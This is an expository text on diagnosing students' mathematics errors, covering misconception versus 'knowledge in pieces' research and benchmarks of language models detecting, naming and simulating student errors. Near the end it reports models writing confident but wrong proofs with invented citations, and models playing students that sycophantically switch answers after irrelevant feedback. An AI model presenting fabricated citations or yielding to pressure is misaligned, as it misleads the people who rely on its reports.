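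The most demanding test of a label is whether a remedy aimed at the cause it names works better than other remedies. Suppose a teacher has labelled some pupils' errors as wrong procedure choices and others' as misconceptions. Within each group, the teacher randomly gives half the pupils practice in choosing methods and the other half a lesson on the underlying concept. In the first group, 70% of the pupils who got the practice then solve new problems, compared with 40% of those who got the lesson. If the second group shows the opposite pattern, the labels help the teacher choose a remedy. If both groups do equally well with the practice and equally worse with the lesson, the labels don't help with that choice.

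Improvement without such a comparison is weak evidence for a diagnosis. In the decimal study, having taken the test before was alone enough to raise the share of pupils who did well by about 10 percentage points, possibly because it drew teachers' or pupils' attention to the topic. A matched remedy can also work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, so its success is stronger evidence when follow-up questions point to the same cause.

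### Knowledge in pieces

All these tests look for a cause that lasts long enough to be measured. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, question whether pupils' wrong ideas are usually that stable. They accept that pupils make systematic errors, but reject the idea that a misconception is a single flawed belief that teachers must remove and replace. In their view, which they call "knowledge in pieces", both beginners and experts have many small pieces of knowledge, and the context affects which ones they use.

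Many of these pieces are correct within limits. Multiplying two whole numbers above 1 does give a larger number, so the pupil with the 6-litre jug has applied a useful idea where it doesn't hold. Smith and colleagues give a similar example from interviews about fractions. Several beginners said that 4/6 is larger than 6/9 because sixths are larger than ninths. Both fractions equal 2/3. The beginners were right about the sizes of sixths and ninths but ignored how many of each there were.

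Older pupils who had mastered fractions still used the beginners' idea, but they had learned when to rely on it. They knew that 7/11 is larger than 7/13 because the numerators are equal and elevenths are larger than thirteenths. Some also applied the idea to 8/11 and 7/15, where the numerators are nearly equal and the fraction with the larger pieces has more of them.

A pupil may also use a method for one kind of task and not for another. One middle-school pupil, KS, converted fractions to a common denominator to add them but not to compare them, and struggled to say whether 3/5 or 5/7 was larger. The interviewer showed him that the same conversion would solve the problem. The conversion gives 21/35 and 25/35, so 22/35, 23/35 and 24/35 lie between them. KS said he understood, but when the interviewer asked whether any numbers lay between 3/5 and 5/7, he didn't think so.

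### Evidence from questions about force

*What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* points out that the two views predict different behaviour. A pupil with a stable misconception should apply it wherever it is relevant, but a pupil with loosely connected ideas may change approach when the setting changes.

Studies of how children understand force have produced conflicting results. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002), in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, questioned 105 Greek pupils from kindergarten to secondary school. Nearly 90% consistently used one of a few meanings of "force" across 27 questions. By the age of 12, a common meaning was that a moving object has acquired a force. Pupils kept this idea after lessons on Newton's laws and added what they learned about gravity, pushes and pulls to it.

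diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, put similar questions to 30 American children and got a very different result. Only 5 matched one of the Greek study's meanings on all ten sets of questions. When the researchers excluded the preschool children, who were hard to interview, and allowed two mismatches, 10 of the remaining 21 matched a meaning. Nine of those 10 fell into a vague category called "gravity and other".

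New questions produced more inconsistency. The relevant physics is the same for a ball moving in a circle on a string and a ball moving round inside a circular tube, but 12 of 18 pupils described the forces differently in the two cases. diSessa and colleagues also cite an experiment by Michael Ranney in which only 20% of people predicted matching paths for a pendulum weight and a trapeze artist released in mid-swing.

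Context doesn't explain all of this variation. Four of the 21 older children gave different answers when the interviewer repeated an identical question, so some of the variation may come from carelessness or guessing. The researchers concluded that pupils' ideas are neither random nor strongly systematic.

Later work looked for reasons the Greek and American results differed so much. Language was one candidate, since the everyday Greek word for force is closer to the scientific meaning than the English one. But results also varied between schools in the United States, where most pupils spoke the same language. Differences in coding didn't explain the gap either. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) applied both studies' coding schemes to interviews with pupils in two Turkish cities. With either scheme, about 10%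 of pupils were fully consistent and about 55% were consistent on at least eight of ten sets.

Choosing between full and near consistency thus changes the result far more than choosing a coding scheme. The higher figure may also overstate consistency, because pupils can match "gravity and other" while giving quite varied explanations. Unreliable coding explains little of the dispute, since coders agreed on 93% of their codes in the Turkish study and 98% of the relevant ones in the American study. They could agree on what a pupil had said without settling whether the pupil had a stable idea of force.

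By 2013 the two sides had moved closer together, and Clark and colleagues report that both now expect a mixture of coherence and fragmentation. A large study of fractions found such a mixture. In *Finding their way* (2026), Di Lonardo Burr, Xu, Li and their colleagues tested 1,055 pupils four times in grades 4 and 5. Pupils soon learned to read a fraction as part of a whole, and this understanding stayed stable, but they often changed strategy on questions about the size of fractions and the numbers between them. Some who had answered correctly went back to treating fractions like whole numbers when lessons introduced a new topic, such as decimals.

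The decimal study fits this picture better than it first seems to. Its pupils were consistent on 30 questions of the same type, but that doesn't show they would use the same idea when shopping or reading a number line. Among pupils who did well on one test and took others later, one in five did worse on at least one later test. Steinle and Stacey think some had been following an incomplete rule, such as comparing only the first two decimal places. That rule doesn't show whether 0.45 or 0.453 is larger, so these pupils may have guessed or gone back to an old misconception that the rule had hidden.

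### Which classes the objection affects

The objection is most serious for misconceptions, because calling an error a misconception implies that a false belief will produce related errors across problems. One wrong comparison of fractions is little evidence of this. A pupil who thinks 4/6 is larger than 6/9 may have a false belief about fractions, but "wrong procedure choice" fits at least as well, because comparing the size of the pieces is a sound method when the numerators are equal.

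A student can also be wrongly labeled as having a knowledge gap. KS had the method he needed, but a test of comparing fractions would have suggested that he lacked it. A test of adding fractions would have suggested that he had it.

A teacher may be wrong to call an error a slip just because the pupil soon solves a similar problem correctly. If the second problem has different wording or a different setting, it may have prompted a better idea. Pupils also sometimes switch from one faulty procedure to another, which is called bug migration, so a changed answer does not always mean a lapse of attention.

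The labels "wrong procedure choice" and "structural misframing" are easier to defend when they describe a single solution. A solver who averages the two times in the tank problem has used an unsuitable method, even if they solve later problems correctly. The objection applies once a teacher concludes that the solver generally chooses poor methods or overlooks how parts interact. That conclusion requires evidence from problems with different settings and formats, as Ranney's pendulum and trapeze problems show.

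Coders can reduce the risk by including the type of task in the label. For KS, "uses common denominators to add fractions but not to compare them" would be more accurate than "knows the method" or "doesn't know it", and a teacher could use it to decide what to practise next.

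## Using language models to diagnose students' errors

A language model can help a teacher with four diagnostic tasks. The table shows the correct result of each for the solver who ignores the 6-hour drain in the tank problem.

| Task | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Detect that the solution is wrong | The answer of 3 hours is wrong |
| Locate the first error | The step that allows 1.5 hours for the second half |
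| Name the cause | Structural misframing, because the solver left out the drain's effect |
| Predict the next answer | 3 hours again if the drain takes 12 hours |

A model can detect a solver's error by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers, without following the solver's steps. To predict the solver's next answer, it has to repeat the same mistake on a new problem.

### Detecting that a solution is wrong

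*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on statics, the study of forces in structures that don't move, and found that the best problem solvers weren't necessarily the most reliable at judging student work. Accuracy at solving problems ranged from 64.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 97% for GPT-6 Astra. The judging tasks included finding planted errors and confirming correct work when the student insisted that it was wrong.

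With handwritten work, a model also has to read the solution before judging it. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,030 images of real pupils' answers. All 11 described work less accurately when it contained an error, even when the researchers compared answers to the same problem. The gap remained when they retested four of the models on neatly redrawn images. In one example, a pupil had drawn 12 squares but a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Among the four retested models, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what most successful pupils had done, so a diagnosis based on such a description could miss the pupil's error.

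The mix of right and wrong answers in a test can also make detection look better than it is. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MathDial, a set of tutoring conversations in which a language model played the student. About 75% of the student responses were correct. When the models received the whole conversation instead of only the last response, they marked 80% of the responses wrong, up from 56%. They caught more mistakes but accepted only 20% of the correct responses, down from 44%.

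The same change raised the models' scores on two other collections, which contained only wrong responses. Even on MathDial, Mistral 7B had the highest accuracy at 63%, while calling every response correct would have scored about 75%.

### Locating the first error

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to harder problems from the MATH collection. Each model received the problem and the faulty solution under three conditions: alone, with a reference solution, and with a corrected version of the faulty solution instead of the reference. The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located exactly.

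| Model | Grade school: alone | With reference | With corrected version | MATH: alone | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 50 | 61 | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 | 58 | 64 | 24 | 34 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 62 | 65 | 24 | 40 | 48 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 54 | 64 | 65 | 39 | 44 | 49 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (size undisclosed) | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 50 | 51 |
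| Qwen 2.5 Math 72B | 45 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 21 |

A reference solution often uses a different method from the student's, so its steps can't be matched to the student's steps. For example, a student solving the tank problem might call the total time t and write t/3 − t/6 = 1, which treats the drain as open from the start and gives 6 hours. A reference solution that adds 1.5 hours and 3 hours has no equation to compare with this one. A corrected version of the student's own solution would begin with t/3 − (t − 1.5)/6 = 1, so the first difference between the two would be the student's error in the drain term.

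Each model rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, changing the student's work only where needed to correct it. Srivatsa and colleagues also examined which features of a problem and its solution predicted success. The best predictor was how closely the comparison solution matched the student's steps up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself mattered very little.

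Rewriting helps only if the model corrects the right step. Qwen 2.5 Math often left the first error uncorrected and added false steps later to reach the reference answer, although it could solve the same problems on its own.

Newer models locate errors much better. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had Claude Opus 5.5 check 200 solutions, half of them faulty, against reference solutions. The problems came from the same two sources. The model found the exact first error in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of the 100 correct solutions. *Cliff* (2026) likewise found strong agreement between a highly capable model and human experts on where solutions first went wrong. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B also did well, although they solved noticeably fewer problems. The scores aren't strictly comparable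 with those in the 2025 study, which used different solutions, but a reference solution now seems to be enough for models to locate errors fairly reliably in problems of this kind.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, prompted models to locate mistakes and roughly identify their type. The prompts follow the three lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Before seeing a step, the model lists the concepts, approach and calculation the step should involve. It then compares the actual step with this list and marks the step as a mistake if it contradicts any of the three. With models such as GPT-4 Turbo, this worked better than simpler prompts.

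However, the three comparisons don't cleanly separate causes. For the solver who ignores the drain, the model's expected time for the second half would be 3 hours, but the solution would give 1.5. The model could therefore report a contradiction in both approach and calculation, although the solver's arithmetic is right.

### Choosing from a list of misconceptions

Lee and colleagues also tested whether their five models could name the misconception behind an error, using 220 examples of algebra errors and a list of 55 misconceptions that educators had validated. The table compares these results with the models' accuracy at detecting mistakes on MathDial from the last response alone.

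| Model | Correct verdicts on MathDial | Misconceptions named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.5% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 34.8% | 43.6% |

Mistral was the best at detecting errors and the worst at naming them, while Qwen3.5 was the best at naming them. A model can therefore detect errors well but diagnose them poorly. The difference may be partly due to the material, since one test used tutoring conversations and the other used algebra errors. Mistral's naming score also rose to 24.1% when the prompt included five examples, so the task's format may partly explain its low score.

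All five models are small. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested stronger ones on 60 questions about what short Python programs do. Each question had a wrong answer that matched one of 30 misconceptions. Given the question and this answer, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right misconception from the list 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 5 96.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B 53.3%. Without the list, GPT-5.6 Sol described the misconception correctly 91.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5 86.7%.

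Errors on these questions are easier to diagnose than those in most real work because Claude Fable 5 wrote each question to reveal a particular misconception. Real errors may be slips or have several possible causes. When Cohn and colleagues used tutoring transcripts, strong models diagnosed conceptual gaps too often.

### Generate, retrieve and rerank

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, worked with 922 real conversations from an online tutoring platform. Human tutors had diagnosed the students, using 546 different labels, most of which appeared only once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 (size undisclosed) received all 546 labels and had to rank the ten likeliest in one go, it was worse at putting the right one first than a program that matched keywords. The researchers therefore divided the task into three steps:

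1. **Generate.** A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, then describes the likely misconception in its own words.
2. **Retrieve.** A smaller model converts this description and every label into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The labels whose numbers are most similar to the description's form a shortlist.
3. **Rerank.** A language model reorders the shortlist by comparing the mathematical ideas and the type of error. The label at the top is the diagnosis.

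In one conversation, a student had chosen 14 as the value of 7². The tutor explained that 7² means 7 × 7, and the student replied "49" and "ok". A keyword search could match almost nothing in the student's words to a misconception. A generated description adds words it could match, such as "exponent" and "multiplies".

Retrieval is fast, but it can confuse labels that share a topic. For example, Claude diagnosed one student as believing that the gradient of a line is its horizontal change, while the tutor had diagnosed a belief that the gradient is where the line crosses the vertical axis. For the line y = 3x + 2, a student with the second belief would give the gradient as 2 instead of 3, and an explanation of horizontal change would not address that error. Reranking can correct some of these confusions. With Claude, it moved the tutor's label to the top in 73 of 229 cases.

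The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B on some of the conversations and tested them on misconceptions that hadn't appeared in training. The trained Qwen model performed best overall, slightly ahead of Claude on some measures. Training led it to write short descriptions in the tutors' style, which were easier to match.

A diagnosis that differs from the tutor's label isn't always bad. For the student who chose 14, the tutor's label was confusing squaring with doubling, while the system's final diagnosis was multiplying the base by the exponent. Both errors turn 7² into 14. Asking for 7³ might distinguish them, because multiplying by the exponent gives 21, whereas a student who confuses only squaring with doubling might get 343.

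Lee and colleagues tried the same three steps with their list of 55 misconceptions. Accuracy improved for four of the five models, with the largest gain for Mistral, from 7.7% to 25.5%. It fell from 54.5% to 51.8% for Qwen3.5, which had been the most accurate when choosing from the full list.

### Predicting a student's next answer

*MalruleLib* tests whether a model can infer a mal-rule from one wrong answer and apply it to another problem, as teachers had to do in the BUGGY game. It contains 101 mal-rules as runnable code and 498 problem templates with blanks for the numbers. The code computes the correct answer and the mal-rule's answer, with the steps for each.

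One mal-rule takes the square root of each term separately, so that √(a² + b²) becomes a + b. The table shows it in two templates.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer from the mal-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find √(x² + 25) when x = 8 | √89 ≈ 9.43 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Find the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north | √73 ≈ 8.54 | 8 + 3 = 11 |

A model given the answer 13 to the first problem should predict 11 for the second. This is harder than predicting the answer to another square-root expression, because the walking problem doesn't mention square roots.

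The next table gives the percentage of correct results for each of the nine models. "Same template" means only the numbers changed between the two problems.

| Model | Solving the problem | Predicting, same template | Predicting, different template | Different template, with the student's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 55.2 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3 | 61.1 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
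| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 29.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 64.9 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 47.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.2 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4 | 47.7 | 34.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 69.8 | 69.9 | 51.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 70.1 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.0 | 77.1 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Average | 65.7 | 56.1 | 40.5 | 46.5 |

How well a model solved problems was a poor indicator of how well it predicted answers. Llama 3.3 70B solved the most problems, but in a different template it predicted far fewer answers than gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model. The solving scores look low for school mathematics, so ambiguous questions or strict answer matching may have lowered some of them.

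In a different template, supplying the student's steps helped eight of the nine models, but Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. One reason the steps help is that a single answer may fit several mal-rules, like the two subtraction bugs that give 55 for 81 − 36. The written steps would show which one the student had used.

Describing the mal-rule in words was less useful than giving an example. Given a description, the models produced the expected wrong answer only 32.3% of the time on average. A phrase such as "distributes the square root over addition" leaves the model to infer where and how to apply the faulty operation.

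The simulated students in *MalruleLib* always apply their mal-rule, however the problem is worded, but real pupils may not. Many of the children in Clements's study could say how much cake was left after someone took a quarter but couldn't calculate 1 − 1/4. Similarly, a pupil who simplifies √(x² + 25) to x + 5 may know that walking diagonally is shorter than going round the corner. If so, the mal-rule's prediction of 11 would be wrong for that pupil.

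### Following a mistake instead of correcting it

Stronger models can apply a misconception reliably in some settings. When Yeltekin and Bauer described a misconception and asked models to answer as a student who held it, Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. Qwen3-Coder 30B did so 45% of the time and otherwise usually gave the correct answer. The task was easier than the one in *MalruleLib* because every question listed the wrong answer as an option, and half were true-or-false.

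Without a list of options, a strong model may correct the student's mistake even when told not to. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models faulty solutions from MathDial with the final answer hidden and told them to continue the reasoning, mistakes included. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. gpt-oss-20b reached the student's wrong answer about half the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, reached it in 70.2% of cases after training on similar solutions.

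Claude Opus 4.6 may have followed the reasoning despite its low score, because it often reached the correct answer, which required departing from the faulty work. Some solutions may also have gone wrong only in the hidden line, leaving no earlier mistake to continue. The Llama model also had an advantage because it was trained on work from the same collection.

Models playing students also abandon a mistake too easily when someone objects to it. Suppose a pupil answers 63 to 182 − 125 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing might lead the pupil to the correct answer, 57, but a comment about a different misconception shouldn't. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) asked seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters to play students in such situations. On problems from *MalruleLib*, Llama 3.3 70B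 switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after relevant feedback and 89% after feedback about a different misconception. It switched 73% of the time when told only that its answer was wrong.

The models were given the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they may sometimes have lacked the information to identify relevant feedback. This missing information doesn't explain why they so often gave the correct answer after feedback that only marked their answer wrong. Training on examples of students who changed their answers only after relevant feedback made the models considerably more selective about when to change theirs.

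## What kinds of error language models make, and whether they resemble students' errors

Researchers have classified language models' errors using much the same categories they use for students' errors. The results go out of date quickly, because the most common errors in one model may not appear in the next. They also depend on which problems are used, as Newman's percentages did.

### Arithmetic, algebra and number theory in 2025

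Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, tested four models on three kinds of problem that they expected to be hard for models. The tasks were to multiply two five-digit numbers, to find two two-digit numbers from their sum and product, and to find positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 3y⁵. One correct answer to that equation is x = 72 and y = 12. Each model attempted ten problems of each kind three times. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

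| Model | Multiplication | Sum and product | Whole-number equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

In the sets that contained wrong answers, Zhang and Graf labelled each step as correct, a procedural error, a conceptual error or an impasse. A step counted as correct if it followed from the previous steps, even if those contained a mistake. Procedural errors, such as slips in copying or arithmetic, were the most common. In the multiplications, they often occurred in the last step, where the model added the partial products.

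The problems partly explain this result, since a long multiplication gives a solver little chance to choose the wrong method or misunderstand how the parts fit together. The conceptual class is also too broad to separate misconceptions from structural misframing, since it includes misunderstanding the problem, representing it incorrectly and drawing a faulty conclusion from one step to the next.

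Some wrong answers came from solutions in which no step was clearly wrong. Zhang and Graf suggest that models predict text instead of calculating, which makes them prone to subtle numerical errors. But o1 labeled the steps, and human experts checked only some of its labels. One of the sets without an identifiable error was o1's own work on the equations, where it had given five wrong answers, so it may have missed its own mistakes. O1's labels agreed well with a human coder's on 70 steps (kappa .737), but the coder was reviewing labels o1 had already assigned, which probably raised the agreement.

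The models could correct many of the errors. When each worked with a second agent, GPT-4o got 14 of the 30 multiplications right instead of 2, and DeepSeek-V3 solved all 30 equations instead of 21.

### Questions with diagrams

Problems that include diagrams produce a different mix of errors. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (Ga and Chang, 2025) tested three models on the 20 five-option earth-science questions in South Korea's university entrance exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 28% of the marks when the models received images of whole pages, and 68% when the researchers typed out the text and supplied each figure separately. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 22% and 20%, about what guessing would earn.

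Ga and Chang classified the 36 wrong answers from this last version by the stage where the model went wrong. If an answer contained two errors, they counted each as half.

| Stage | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 43% | Reads a latitude of 45° on a graph as 60° |
| Conceptualisation | 15% | Matches two galaxy spectra to the wrong types of galaxy |
| Reasoning | 25% | Assumes without evidence that one quantity must be dark energy |
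| Knowledge and generation | 17% | Gives the wrong date for the extinction of a group of fossils |

The stages resemble Newman's but are no easier to separate. In one question, two models relied on a general fact about melting in the Earth's mantle when they should have checked a diagram to see whether a rock would melt. Ga and Chang call this "process hallucination" and put it in the last class, but one could equally call it a failure to read the diagram. The two models that scored about as well as guessing produced 30 of the 36 wrong answers. If they were in effect guessing, their explanations may reveal little about why they chose those answers.

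Newer models still make many perception errors. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models between December 2025 and January 2026 on 21 physics questions that had never been online. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 first-year physics students averaged 62%.

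In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it, and the solver must say whether the drone's speed is greater as seen from the boat or from a bridge. It is greater from the boat. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, for example, a passenger sees the drone move at 5. About 84% of the students got this right, but GPT-5.2 said all 30 times that the answer depended on the actual speeds. Its error was structural misframing, because it described the drone as flying partly along the river and then applied the correct physics to that mistaken description.

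GPT-5.2 took the main test with extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on helped check the coders' labels, because more reasoning should correct errors in physics but not a misread picture. Accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a pendulum question where the coders had blamed the physics, and stayed near zero on the drone question. But it also rose from 7% to 90% on another question where the coders had mostly blamed the picture, so more reasoning can apparently help with some of those errors too.

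### Errors in proofs by 2026 models

Grading proofs reveals errors that checking only final answers can miss. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write four solutions to each of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. A language model marked the proofs, and each proof that fell short of full marks was assigned one main reason for the lost marks. The table shows the most common reasons for five of the models.

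| Model | Proofs below full marks, out of 400 | Missing core mechanism | Wrong mathematical target | False lemma | Format or unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 49% | 18% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 59% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 271 | 39% | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 349 | 35% | 30% | 15% | 1% |
| SU-01 | 319 | 15% | 10% | 7% | 59% |

A proof with a missing core mechanism lacks the central idea the argument needs. A proof with the wrong target proves or optimises something other than what the problem requires, which is often a form of misframing. Calculation slips are not among the main classes here, although they were in the 2025 study of arithmetic and algebra, but the two studies tested different models on different problems.

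The label "missing core mechanism" describes what a proof lacks but doesn't explain why the model left it out. The model might not have known the idea, might have known it and chosen another method, or might have misunderstood the structure of the problem. The labels are also less well tested than the marks. People reviewed 50 of the marks and fully accepted 45, but they didn't review the reasons for the lost marks.

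The first-error rule works badly for proofs like these. *AdvancedMathBench* points out that models often make a minor slip before the error that ruins the argument, so labelling only the first error would exaggerate the number of slips. Its experts therefore read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error separately from errors that a small correction would fix.

The format of a proof can also change how the same weakness appears. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) tested proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On the harder problems, most of the failed proofs sampled from Gemini 3.1 Pro were incomplete. In *ComBench*, which used ordinary prose, the same model's failed proofs mostly lacked the central idea. Both results could reflect the same difficulty, since a gap in a Lean proof shows up as an unproved step, while in prose a model can continue without marking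 the gap.

Models' answers may also hide gaps in knowledge that a student would admit to. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* describes a test in which mathematicians gave models ten questions from their own unpublished research. The models produced long, well-presented proofs that were wrong, rather than responding with "I don't know". The paper's own examples, from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, include invented citations. By contrast, some pupils in the tutoring transcripts that Cohn and colleagues studied said that they didn't know.

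### Wrong answers that turn out to be right

An error profile is reliable only if the marking behind it is accurate. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. On three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, answer key or grading program, and four to the model.

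In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and gave no credit. An automatic method such as ErrorMap, which starts from answers already marked wrong, would look for a mistake in a correct solution.

Genuine errors were more common on tests written by experts. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions and corrected the grading. About a fifth of the attempts were still wrong.

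Judging proofs is less mechanical but can go wrong in a similar way. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in proofs by Claude Opus. Three of the proofs were correct, but the judge had marked them down for leaving out an unnecessary case that appeared in a longer human proof.

The model corrected all 26 faulty proofs after being given a summary of the error to avoid, so it evidently could do the mathematics. It might also have corrected some of them on a second attempt without the summary. Newman's interviewers checked for this possibility with pupils by first asking them to try again without help.

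### What makes a word problem harder

A model can resemble a student by having difficulty with the same problems. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (Opedal et al., 2024) tested this with pairs of word problems that differed in one feature known to affect children's performance. Three sets of 500 pairs tested comprehension, planning and carrying out the calculation, respectively. The table gives simplified examples, in which Alice has 5 apples, and the accuracy of two models when told to work step by step.

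| Stage | Easier for children | Harder for children | GPT-4 Turbo, easier and harder | Llama 2 70B Chat, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. How many does he have? | Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. How many does he have? | 90.4% and 72.4% | 82.8% and 61.4% |
| Planning | Alice gives Bob 3 apples. How many does she have left? | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. How many does he have? | 99.2% and 91.4% | 99.0% and 76.2% |
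| Execution | Requires 587 − 243 | Requires 612 − 268 | 99.6% and 99.6% | 97.0% and 95.8% |

The comprehension pairs test for the consistency effect. Every model did worse when the keyword was misleading, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 23 tests. Almost all the models also did worse on comparison problems than on transfer problems. But carrying and borrowing, which make arithmetic harder for children, had a significant effect in only one of 23 tests.

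Telling a model to reason step by step often widened the gaps. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the accuracy gap between problems with helpful keywords and those with misleading ones grew from 4.6 to 38.4 percentage points. This may partly be because the model solved at most 16% of problems without written steps, which left little room for a difference.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between the stages is still useful. The experiment measured how often the models were wrong, not which wrong answers they gave. A child misled by "more" in the example would add and answer 8 instead of 2. A model could do worse on the same problem without making that error.

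### Whether models choose the same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct comparison. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question. When the models chose a letter and got it wrong, they picked the wrong option that students chose most often between 49.2% and 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33.3%.

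The match was much weaker, ranging from 38.7% to 43.7%, when the researchers measured how likely each model was to produce the text of each option without seeing the others. Some of the resemblance therefore depends on how the researchers present the options.

Because students disagree with each other, the rate at which they choose the most common wrong answer is also a useful comparison, alongside chance. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. Of the students who got this question wrong, 46% (30/65) picked the most common distractor. On questions like this, a model whose wrong answers matched that distractor half the time would be about as typical as a student.

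Two 2026 studies tested how well models could imitate or predict students' answers, not whether the models' own mistakes resemble students', and the results varied. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played students at different levels, and their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31% to 47% of the questions. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models predicted students' choices. They had moderate success identifying the most common distractor, but most did no better than chance at identifying the least common one.

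Tufino and colleagues examined the models' own mistakes and found little resemblance to students' errors. A model that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option repeatedly, while students spread their answers more widely. In ten cases, a model chose one wrong option in more than a quarter of its attempts at a question. That option was never the most common wrong answer among students.

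When models can answer freely, they can make errors that no test designer anticipated. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic reasoning tasks, ten times each. These tasks usually lead people into known biases, but those biases accounted for only 37% of Claude 2's wrong answers, the highest share of any model, and 22% of GPT-4's.

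The higher rate in the multiple-choice study isn't surprising, since there were only three wrong options and test writers design distractors to attract people. The model's ability may also matter. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which smaller models mostly made unusual errors, larger ones made the intuitive errors that people make, and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly. If that pattern is general, models may make humanlike errors only at an intermediate level of ability.

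### The same answer for a different reason

A model and a student may give the same wrong answer for different reasons. On the Monty Hall problem, one of the reasoning tasks, Llama 2 7B wrongly answered that switching doors doesn't matter. Many people give the same answer because they assume that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. The model instead wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, and then concluded that the outcome was the same either way.

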